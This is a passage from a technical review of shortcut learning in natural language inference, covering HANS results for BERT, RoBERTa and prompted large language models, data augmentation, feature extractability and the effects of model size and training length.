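|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, single sentence | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Passivization, single sentence | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| Passivization, original premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Both changes, single sentence | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Both changes, original premise | 42 | 25 | 36 |
| Shuffled words | 26 | 19 | 35 |
| None (100 runs) | 28 | 28 | 28 |

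Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% to 85% throughout.

If the standard deviation between runs is 12 points, as in the baseline, the mean of five runs has to differ from 28% by about 11 points to be distinguishable from random variation. None of the shuffled sets differs by that much. Merely showing BERT that scrambled words have unpredictable labels doesn't help, which agrees with Min and colleagues' conclusion that the transformations need to reflect syntax.

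Inversion worked much better when a sentence was paired with its own inversion than when the original premise was paired with the inverted hypothesis, probably because of word overlap. A sentence and its inversion share almost all their words, so the pair is a direct counterexample to the lexical overlap heuristic. The original premise usually has different words from the inverted hypothesis, so that pair provides little evidence about the heuristic.

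### Where the improvement spread

The next table breaks down the results, in percent, for inversion from a single sentence. The last two columns show accuracy on the entailed pairs with a similar construction or in the same category.

| Construction or category | Non-entailed, MNLI only | + 101 pairs | + 405 pairs | + 1,215 pairs | Entailed, MNLI only | Entailed, + 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
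| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 | 100 | 67 |
| All subsequence pairs | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 | 99 | 85 |
| All constituent pairs | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 | 99 | 97 |

The results for prepositional phrases and relative clauses are the best evidence for the Missed Connection Hypothesis. None of the added pairs was built to teach these constructions, and their vocabulary differed from that of HANS, yet adding 405 pairs roughly doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with either construction. Accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by 14 and 10 points, far less than the gains on the non-entailed pairs. A model that lacked the necessary information could hardly have learned it from so few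 examples of a different construction.

Accuracy on the non-entailed passives rose from 1% to 29% with 405 added pairs but only to 13% with 1,215. Min and colleagues suggest that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold for passives, meaning BERT would need many more examples to learn how they affect inference. Adding 1,215 passivization pairs left accuracy at 1%, which seems to support this. But the passive sentence was the hypothesis in these pairs and is the premise in HANS, so they did not train BERT directly on the kind of pair HANS tests.

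On subsequence pairs, augmented BERT labeled 23% of the non-entailed pairs as non-entailment, but it also gave that label to 15% of the entailed ones, so it distinguished the two barely better than before. The main exception was pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. Results on constituent pairs hardly changed.

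Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 96% to 77%, and overall HANS accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%. A mix of 405 inversion and passivization pairs gave a better balance, with 64% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 92% on the entailed ones and 65% on all of HANS. Some methods that debias BERT with a second, biased model reached 66% to 69% overall, but they change the training procedure, which Min and colleagues deliberately kept the same.

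### Syntax or word order

Min and colleagues conclude that inversion led BERT to use abstract syntactic representations. A simpler rule could explain much of the same pattern. In the HANS examples of the four lexical overlap constructions that improved most, a noun that follows the verb in the premise comes before it in the hypothesis:

- The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators.
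- The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager.
- The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists.
- The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists.

The inverted MNLI sentences have the same property. A model could therefore learn to reject pairs in which a noun has moved to the other side of the verb, without identifying who did what.

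This rule would also explain the failures. In a non-entailed passive such as "The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers", both nouns stay on the same side of "helped", so the rule would not lead BERT to reject the pair. In an entailed passive, the nouns change sides. After augmentation, BERT rejected 33% of these pairs, up from none, and was more likely to reject an entailed passive than a non-entailed one. Subsequence and constituent pairs never reorder the premise, so the rule doesn't apply to them either.

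However, a model that strictly followed this rule would reject every entailed passive, and BERT accepted two thirds of them. It must also have been using something else, perhaps the words "were" and "by". The results fit a mixture of sensitivity to word order and some knowledge of grammatical roles. In either case, BERT already had information that it was not using, so the Missed Connection Hypothesis holds at least for word order, though it is less certain for syntax in general.

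In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained 1,191 small LSTM models to label sequences of ten numbers. A "strong" feature, such as two equal numbers next to each other, determined the label. A "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, accompanied the strong one in the initial 200,000 examples. They then added counterexamples that had only one of the two features.

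Jha and colleagues classify the pairs of Min and colleagues as examples with only the weak feature. When Jha and colleagues added such examples to the training data, their LSTMs got better at ignoring the weak feature when it appeared alone, but did not become significantly more accurate on examples with only the strong feature. When counterexamples made up no more than about 1% of the training data, the models tended to replace one rule based on the weak feature with another. Min and colleagues added less than 1%. But under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, counterexamples bring out a model's existing knowledge of the strong feature. These LSTMs had no such knowledge because they were not pretrained.

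In this scheme, the missing counterexamples for NLI are entailed pairs with little word overlap. Adding inverted sentences does not supply them. Jha and colleagues note that people would probably have to write these pairs, whereas a program can generate non-entailed pairs with high overlap from templates.

### Removing counterexamples

MNLI already contains a few hundred non-entailed pairs with full overlap, and a model can learn from these too. To test how much they matter, Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed MNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, removed increasing numbers of the highest-overlap pairs, and fine-tuned several models on the remaining data. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random pairs.

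Removing training examples at random did not change accuracy on HANS, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. When the removed pairs made up 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. With the full training data, BERT-base had scored 62.5%, and a BERT that started from random weights had scored 49.9%.

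Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from rare counterexamples but doesn't let them extrapolate to patterns that are absent from the training data. This is compatible with the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since models need both pretraining and examples that show the relevance of what they learned from it.

However, the experiment removed 6.4% of the training set, or about 25,000 pairs. By the paper's count, MNLI has 727 clear counterexamples, meaning non-entailed pairs with full overlap, so nearly all the removed pairs had only partial overlap. Removing them also makes partial overlap a better predictor of entailment. The fall to 50% therefore shows that non-entailed pairs with high overlap matter as a group, but it doesn't show that the 727 alone are responsible for BERT's advantage.

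In a more precise test on paraphrases, they trained BERT on the Quora question pairs together with MNLI and other datasets, and tested it on PAWS.

| Pairs removed from the training data | Accuracy on PAWS (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 228 random Quora pairs | 44.3 |
| 228 non-paraphrases with full overlap, from Quora | 38.2 |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0 |
| 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, from MNLI | 44.3 |

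Most of the benefit of the extra datasets came from only 228 of about 364,000 question pairs, since BERT trained on Quora alone scored 36.1%. The corresponding MNLI pairs made almost no difference to paraphrase detection. Counterexamples thus seem to help mainly on their own task, even when the model trains on both tasks at once.

For NLI, Tu and colleagues added SNLI, the Quora pairs and PAWS to MNLI. BERT's score on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, almost entirely on lexical overlap:

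| HANS category (entailed and non-entailed) | MNLI only | MNLI with the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 89.5 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 61.9 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 | 53.1 |

Accuracy on subsequence pairs stayed close to 50%, as it did after inversion. Most of MNLI's counterexamples involve lexical overlap, which Tu and colleagues suggest is why that category improved most. If so, BERT would need training data that better covers the other two categories.

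The number of examples a model needs also depends on the pattern it has to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 HANS pairs, every model quickly reached 100% on the rest of HANS. With the same number of PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly and barely reached 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex parse trees. The perfect scores after HANS-like augmentation are therefore partly due to the simplicity of the templates.

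### How easily the model can read a feature

Both hypotheses assume that a pretrained model either has a feature or lacks it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, treat this as a matter of degree. Earlier researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy, so they ask why a model would still prefer word overlap. They propose that two quantities together predict which feature a fine-tuned model uses: how easily a classifier can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the training data contains against the shortcut.

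They measure how easy a feature is to extract by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels for that feature to someone who has only the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the receiver trains a classifier on everything received so far and uses it to predict the next block:

MDL = Σ −log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the probability that the latest classifier gives to the correct label *y*ᵢ of sentence *x*ᵢ. A label predicted with 50% probability takes one bit to encode, and one predicted with 99% probability takes about 0.014 bits. If a classifier learns the feature from a few examples, the later labels take almost no bits to encode and the MDL is low.

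A target feature *t* always determines the label, and a spurious feature *s* usually accompanies it. The relative extractability of the target is MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), where MDL is minimum description length. A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. The evidence against the spurious feature is the share of training examples that have *s* without *t*.

Lovering and colleagues first trained LSTMs on number sequences like those of Jha and colleagues, with the number 2 as the shortcut. When the target was the presence of the number 1, its relative extractability was about 1.3, and the model made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, its relative extractability was about 0.001, and the model relied on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted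 it.

They then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Their grammars produced 20 pairs, each with a target and a shortcut. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the sentence starts with a word such as "often". Each training set began with 2,000 examples, and the share that contradicted the shortcut ranged from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they found the lowest share at which the model's F-score on the test sentences was above 0.99.

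The table shows how this minimum share correlates with relative extractability across the 20 pairs. Spearman's ρ compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Model | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even if no training example separated the two. BERT and T5 also learned all the targets when there was no competing shortcut, so their failures in the main experiment were not due to an inability to represent the target.

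This plausibly explains the augmentation results, though Lovering and colleagues did not test NLI. Non-entailed pairs with full overlap make up about 0.07% of MNLI by the HANS paper's count. Adding 1,215 inverted pairs raises the share to about 0.4%, and adding the 30,000 HANS-like pairs instead, half of them non-entailed, raises it to 3.6%. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 28%, 73% and 100% respectively. Word overlap is probably very easy to extract, so BERT would need more evidence than MNLI provides before it used grammatical roles instead. Constructions whose roles are harder to extract, perhaps passives, would need even more. On this account, the two hypotheses of Min and colleagues describe opposite ends of a scale.

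Similar patterns appear outside supervised fine-tuning of text classifiers. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had the target feature and negative text when it did not. With the easiest target, GPT-2 ignored the shortcut without seeing any counterexamples. Three harder targets required counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50%. Results were mixed for prompts with the target but not the shortcut, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that image classifiers rely on a picture's background more than its predictive value justifies, because the background is more available to them than the bird they must classify.

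The correlations don't establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest changing extractability directly, for instance by training a model to parse sentences before fine-tuning it on the target task. An increase in accuracy also doesn't show whether the added examples brought out existing knowledge or taught something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure for this, which subtracts the number of bits the fully trained model would need for the training labels from the MDL of those labels. The difference estimates how much predictive information the model absorbed from the training data. For the 405 inverted pairs, a small value would favour the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since BERT would have had little left to learn from them.

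## Larger models, longer training and current language models

Lovering and colleagues argue that a model needs fewer counterexamples to a shortcut when pretraining has made the correct feature easy to extract. If so, models with better pretraining should do better on HANS, even after fine-tuning on the same MNLI pairs. BERT-base, from 2018, is small by later standards, and HANS results now exist for models with 4 million to many billions of weights.

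### Model size and longer fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They measured reliance on overlap with a score called HEUR:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong

For HANS, the table gives accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs. The gap between the two is 100 points for a model that always follows the heuristic and 0 for a model that labels every pair correctly. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times, with different seeds and two learning rates, and took medians after one pass over MNLI and after six. Each arrow goes from the one-pass median to the six-pass median. The last column is the mean of the two median HANS accuracies.

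| Model | MNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed | HEUR | Mean of both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4 million weights) | 64.0 → 68.6 | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 | 50 → 50 |
| BERT-mini (11 million) | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 49 → 50 |
| BERT-medium (41 million) | 79.0 → 81.0 | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 71.2 → 37.1 | 49 → 52 |
| BERT-base (110 million) | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50 → 53 |
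| BERT-large (about 350 million) | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59 → 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 55 → 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 7.2 | 91 → 96 |

The paper prints a HEUR of 4.2 for RoBERTa-large after six passes, but the two accuracies it gives differ by 7.2.

MNLI accuracy hardly reflects these changes. Five more passes raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI and by 67 points on the non-entailed HANS pairs. After one pass, RoBERTa-large was 2 points ahead of RoBERTa-base on MNLI and 72 points ahead on the non-entailed pairs. Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on lexical overlap and that longer fine-tuning can lead a model to abandon it. The effect of longer training is consistent with Tu and colleagues' finding that training loss falls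 slowly on non-entailed pairs with high overlap.

HEUR alone exaggerates the improvement, because a model that guesses also gets 0. BERT-mini's HEUR fell from 91 to 28, but after six passes the model labelled 64% of the entailed pairs and 65% of the non-entailed ones as entailment. It answered "entailment" less often but had not learned to tell the two apart. BERT-base changed similarly. Among the BERT models, only BERT-large clearly separated entailed from non-entailed pairs, and both RoBERTa models did so better after six passes. Size alone doesn't reliably predict performance either, since after one pass BERT-base got fewer non-entailed pairs right than BERT-medium did.

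The BERT-base figures also disagree with other studies. On the same part of HANS, the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues averaged 62% over both halves after three passes, while Tu and colleagues measured 76%. Results can differ between laboratories even with the same recipe. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that ten new runs of McCoy and colleagues' recipe averaged 52% on all of HANS, against 57% for the original 100. The paper says newer hardware and software may have slightly changed the resulting weights. It also reports that fine-tuning for more than ten passes significantly raises HANS scores, which supports the general claim about longer training.

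### Paraphrases and reading comprehension

The gains were smaller on other tasks. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model pretrained to detect replaced words, on the Quora question pairs and tested them on 677 PAWS pairs. The best model, ELECTRA-large after six passes through the training data, correctly classified 93.7% of the paraphrases but only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases. Its overall accuracy was 56.6%, whereas always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%. After six passes, RoBERTa-large had a HEUR of 70.9, no better than RoBERTa-base's 68.2.

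For reading comprehension, the shortcut is to treat a question as answerable if its words appear in the passage. SQuAD 2.0, a standard dataset, pairs Wikipedia passages with questions, some of which the passage does not answer. Bandel and colleagues took questions that shared at most 40% of their content words with the passage and had crowdworkers rewrite them to share more than 85% without changing their meaning. One passage, on the borders of southern California, answers "What borders with the state of Nevada?" (the Mojave Desert) but not "What is at the south border with Arizona?". The resulting test set, ALSQA, has 365 questions.

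After one pass over SQuAD 2.0, the small, base and large versions of ELECTRA correctly rejected 31%, 54% and 71% of the unanswerable ALSQA questions. All three accepted about 90% of the answerable ones. Here, accuracy on the standard test also rose with model size, from 72% for the small model to 90% for the large one. Longer training changed the results on ALSQA by less than two points. Bandel and colleagues suggest that the models had already stopped relying on the heuristic during the first pass. Their evidence is that HEUR for ELECTRA-large was a few points higher halfway through that pass, but on a set this small that is a difference of a few questions.

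### Whether larger models start out better

A larger model might rely less on overlap because it has more weights to adjust during fine-tuning, or because its pretraining already prepared it to learn from rare cases. Bandel and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested it without fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written in June 2022, after the models' pretraining, and ranked them by the probability that three sizes of GPT-2 gave them. They then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on the most and the least probable fifth. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability.

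| Model | Perplexity, probable sentences | Perplexity, improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

The large models were slightly better than the base models on probable sentences (4% for BERT and 8% for RoBERTa) but much better on improbable ones (15% and 33%). Bandel and colleagues speculate that a model good at handling rare sentences in pretraining can also learn from the rare MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic.

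Better prediction of improbable sentences may be necessary for learning from rare counterexamples, but it is not sufficient. Perplexity on improbable sentences fell from 75.6 for BERT-tiny to 11.2 for BERT-base, but after fine-tuning both models still scored close to 50% on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

### How much text a model needs before it prefers grammar

RoBERTa differs from BERT mainly in the amount of text used for pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of pretraining data size. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

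They then fine-tuned each model to sort single sentences into two classes, using training data that fit two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence in class 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence in class 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has an "-ing" main verb but no "the". A model that learned the grammatical rule puts it in class 1, and one that learned to look for "the" puts it in class 0. Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks by combining four linguistic features with five surface features, and used different sentence templates for training and testing.

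Their linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the labels under the grammatical rule:

LBS = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct answers in class 1 and class 0, and FP and FN are the numbers of sentences wrongly put in class 1 and class 0. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule. If both classes are equally common among the labels and among the model's answers, the score equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

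Control tasks showed that models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic features when no surface feature competed with them. But these models preferred the surface rule when both rules were available. Only RoBERTa-base chose the grammatical rule with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with examples that contradicted the surface rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to the grammatical rule, and RoBERTa-base needed few or none.

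This agrees with the Missed Connection Hypothesis of Min and colleagues, under which a model has the relevant information but does not use it. It also suggests why BERT does so badly on HANS, since counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic make up less than 0.07% of MNLI, a smaller share than the lowest that Warstadt and colleagues added to their training data. The comparison is loose, however, because their tasks involve one sentence, so none of the surface features is word overlap. RoBERTa-base also learned from kinds of text that the other models' smaller corpora lacked, such as news and web pages, and some of those models may have been smaller networks, chosen to prevent overfitting.

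A similar delay appears in modern language models, which predict the next word of a text and can do a task from instructions without fine-tuning. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) pretrained two networks of the Llama 3 design, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested both at intervals, with four solved examples in each prompt. The 8-billion network never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. The published Llama 3.1 model of that size does better, so the researchers infer that it learned the task late in its much longer pretraining. These tests measure when a network becomes able to do NLI from a prompt, not when it starts to rely on grammar more than word overlap.

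### Prompted language models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three heuristics, half of them entailed, and on 3,000 MNLI pairs for comparison. In one condition the models answered directly, and in another the prompt asked them to reason step by step first. The table gives accuracy in percent, with HANS results averaged over the three heuristics. The MNLI column is for direct answers with three labels, so guessing would score 33%.

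| Model | MNLI | Entailed, direct | Non-entailed, direct | Entailed, step by step | Non-entailed, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 96.0 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 82.6 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 72.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.5 | 82.0 | 77.1 | 72.2 |
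| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 65.8 | 40.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 79.1 | 27.3 | 80.1 | 28.3 |

GPT-4 was the only model that did well on both the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS. It rejected every non-entailed lexical overlap pair, including the passives that all 100 BERT runs failed on, but when it answered directly it accepted 27% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 20% of the non-entailed constituent pairs. The weakest models could barely do NLI, so their HANS scores are little evidence about any heuristic. Mistral-7B got 82% of the non-entailed pairs right only because it tended to reject pairs in general, including nearly half of the entailed ones.

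Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their results on non-entailed pairs support this for some models, but the gains usually came with losses on the entailed pairs. With reasoning, LLaMA2-Chat-13B went from rejecting 16% of the non-entailed pairs to rejecting 58%, but it also went from rejecting 2% of the entailed pairs to rejecting 45%. Averaged over entailed and non-entailed pairs, reasoning changed the scores of seven models by less than 4 points, and only Mistral-7B gained more (7 points). GPT-4 improved from 80% to 94% on the non-entailed constituent pairs and fell from 74% to 61% on the subsequence pairs.

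A model's written reasoning can also contain the error. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the two sentences were "syntactically identical" and answered "entailment".

### Size and examples in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues also report that larger LLaMA models relied more on shortcuts, a pattern called inverse scaling. Their direct-answer results, again averaged over the three heuristics, show where this holds.

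| Model | No examples: entailed | No examples: non-entailed | Three MNLI examples: entailed | Three MNLI examples: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 70.1 | 37.3 | 58.6 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 92.4 | 24.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 99.8 | 2.8 |

Without examples, the largest model got more of the non-entailed pairs right than the smallest. With three solved MNLI pairs in the prompt, the largest model answered "entailment" almost every time, but the smallest was hardly better at telling entailed and non-entailed pairs apart. Averaged over the entailed and non-entailed halves, the three models scored 57%, 58% and 51%. The main change with size was a stronger lean towards "entailment".

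In the newer LLaMA 3 series, the 70-billion-parameter model rejected only 11% of the non-entailed constituent pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter model rejected 40%. Both scored about 71% on HANS as a whole. Bandel and colleagues found that larger models clearly did better, but they fine-tuned their models on all of MNLI, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

Three MNLI examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the entailed pairs from 65% to 94% and lowered it on the non-entailed pairs from 61% to 24%. BERT's accuracy had shifted in the same way after Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned it on 32 MNLI pairs.

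When Yuan and colleagues instead took the examples from HANS pairs they had not used for testing, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 83% of the entailed pairs and 61% of the non-entailed pairs right. They describe this as still worse than giving no examples, which is true for some categories, but mean accuracy across the two halves was 72%, up from 63% without examples.

### Large models fine-tuned on MNLI

Fine-tuning a large model on MNLI repeats the original experiment with a stronger pretrained model. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024, on only 1,000 MNLI pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label.

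They also tried to steer the models away from the heuristics in words. One method put an instruction in front of every training pair, which included "Do not predict entailment merely because the hypothesis words appear in the premise". Their own method, Contrastive Prior Steering, uses this instruction together with a misleading one that recommends the heuristics. It minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

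L₀ is the ordinary loss on the correct label, L₊ is the loss when the good instruction precedes the pair, and L₋ is the loss when the misleading one does. The minus sign penalises the model for predicting the correct label under the misleading instruction. Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and chose λ between 0.3 and 1. They gave no instructions at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | MNLI (matched, two labels) | Entailed HANS pairs | Non-entailed HANS pairs |
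|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Plain | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | With instruction | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Contrastive | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With instruction | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

After plain fine-tuning, both models still labelled more than half of the non-entailed pairs as entailed. They did far better than BERT-base, which averaged about 15% accuracy on these pairs over its 100 runs, but they show the same asymmetry between entailed and non-entailed pairs. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs has about six with full word overlap, and often all of them are entailed. The models could hardly have learned from such a sample that full overlap does not guarantee entailment.

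The contrastive method gained 8 points for LLaMA and 5 for Qwen on the non-entailed pairs, with little loss on the entailed ones, so it did more than make the models predict "non-entailment" more often. Qwen's 5-point gain may be due to chance. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, BERT-base's scores on all of HANS had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies about 3 points on the non-entailed half if the entailed half hardly varies. With that spread and the three seeds that Gao and colleagues list, a difference would need to be about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

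*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) tested whether training on machine-written pairs makes models rely more on the heuristics. Zhang and Pavlick made six starting models by adding a new classifier to Llama-2-7B and fine-tuning it on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B as a generator of MNLI-style pairs. They then trained each starting model on 18,020 to 73,080 more pairs, either from MNLI or from the generator.

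Before training, they counted the pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise.

| Source | Entailed, full overlap | Neutral, full overlap | Contradiction, full overlap | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (391,722 pairs) | 2,139 | 69 | 172 | 89.9% |
| Generated (1,819,813 pairs) | 24,360 | 690 | 1,504 | 91.7% |

The MNLI counts are close to those of McCoy and colleagues and well below the count of Tu and colleagues. The generator produced overlapping pairs more than twice as often as the crowdworkers did, but the link between full overlap and entailment was only slightly stronger in the generated pairs.

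The effect on HANS was mixed. Zhang and Pavlick had expected MNLI accuracy to rise and HANS accuracy to fall, but this happened clearly only for the model that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. In most settings, adding MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding generated pairs did. They also built a biased training set from the generated pairs, in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on this set reduced accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs to nearly zero. Llama-2-7B therefore still adopts the heuristic readily when it consistently gives the right answer on the training data.

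### Word frequency, memorised statements and added phrases

Large models also use surface cues that HANS cannot detect. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, measured how common each sentence's verbs are in everyday text. In entailed pairs, the verbs in the hypothesis tend to be more common than those in the premise, and in non-entailed pairs the reverse holds. The difference is small in MNLI, where the average frequency for entailed pairs, on their scale, is 69.3 in the premise and 72.7 in the hypothesis. In a corpus of entailment graphs, which link verbs that imply one another, the averages are 36 and 209.

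They split Levy/Holt, a test set in which each sentence links two names with a verb, into pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that go against it. The table gives the area under the curve, which summarises accuracy across thresholds for answering "entailment", before and after fine-tuning on the entailment graphs.

| Model | Follows pattern, before | Against pattern, before | Follows pattern, after | Against pattern, after |
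|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement from fine-tuning was on the pairs that follow the pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that frequency works as a cue because general words are more common than specific ones. For example, "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y", and "talk" is the more common verb. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, the more general verb of a pair was about three times as frequent on average. Like word overlap, frequency is therefore partly a by-product of entailment, and it too fails on pairs that break the pattern. But the two cues are distinct. A model could rely heavily on frequency and still pass HANS, because the verb in a HANS hypothesis always comes from the premise.

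Memorisation is another possible shortcut. A model may output "entailment" because it has seen the hypothesis stated as a fact, regardless of the premise. According to Cheng and colleagues, McKenna et al. (2023) found that language models benefit from memorised patterns and use them as shortcuts in inference. HANS is a poor test for this because its hypotheses, such as "The doctor paid the actor", are not recorded facts that a model could have memorised.

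Yuan and colleagues found that the kind of edit Naik and colleagues used on LSTMs also misleads GPT-4. They appended a true but irrelevant phrase with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of their MNLI pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. The phrase adds new words as well as a negation, so this result cannot separate the effects of the two cues.

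### HANS in the training data

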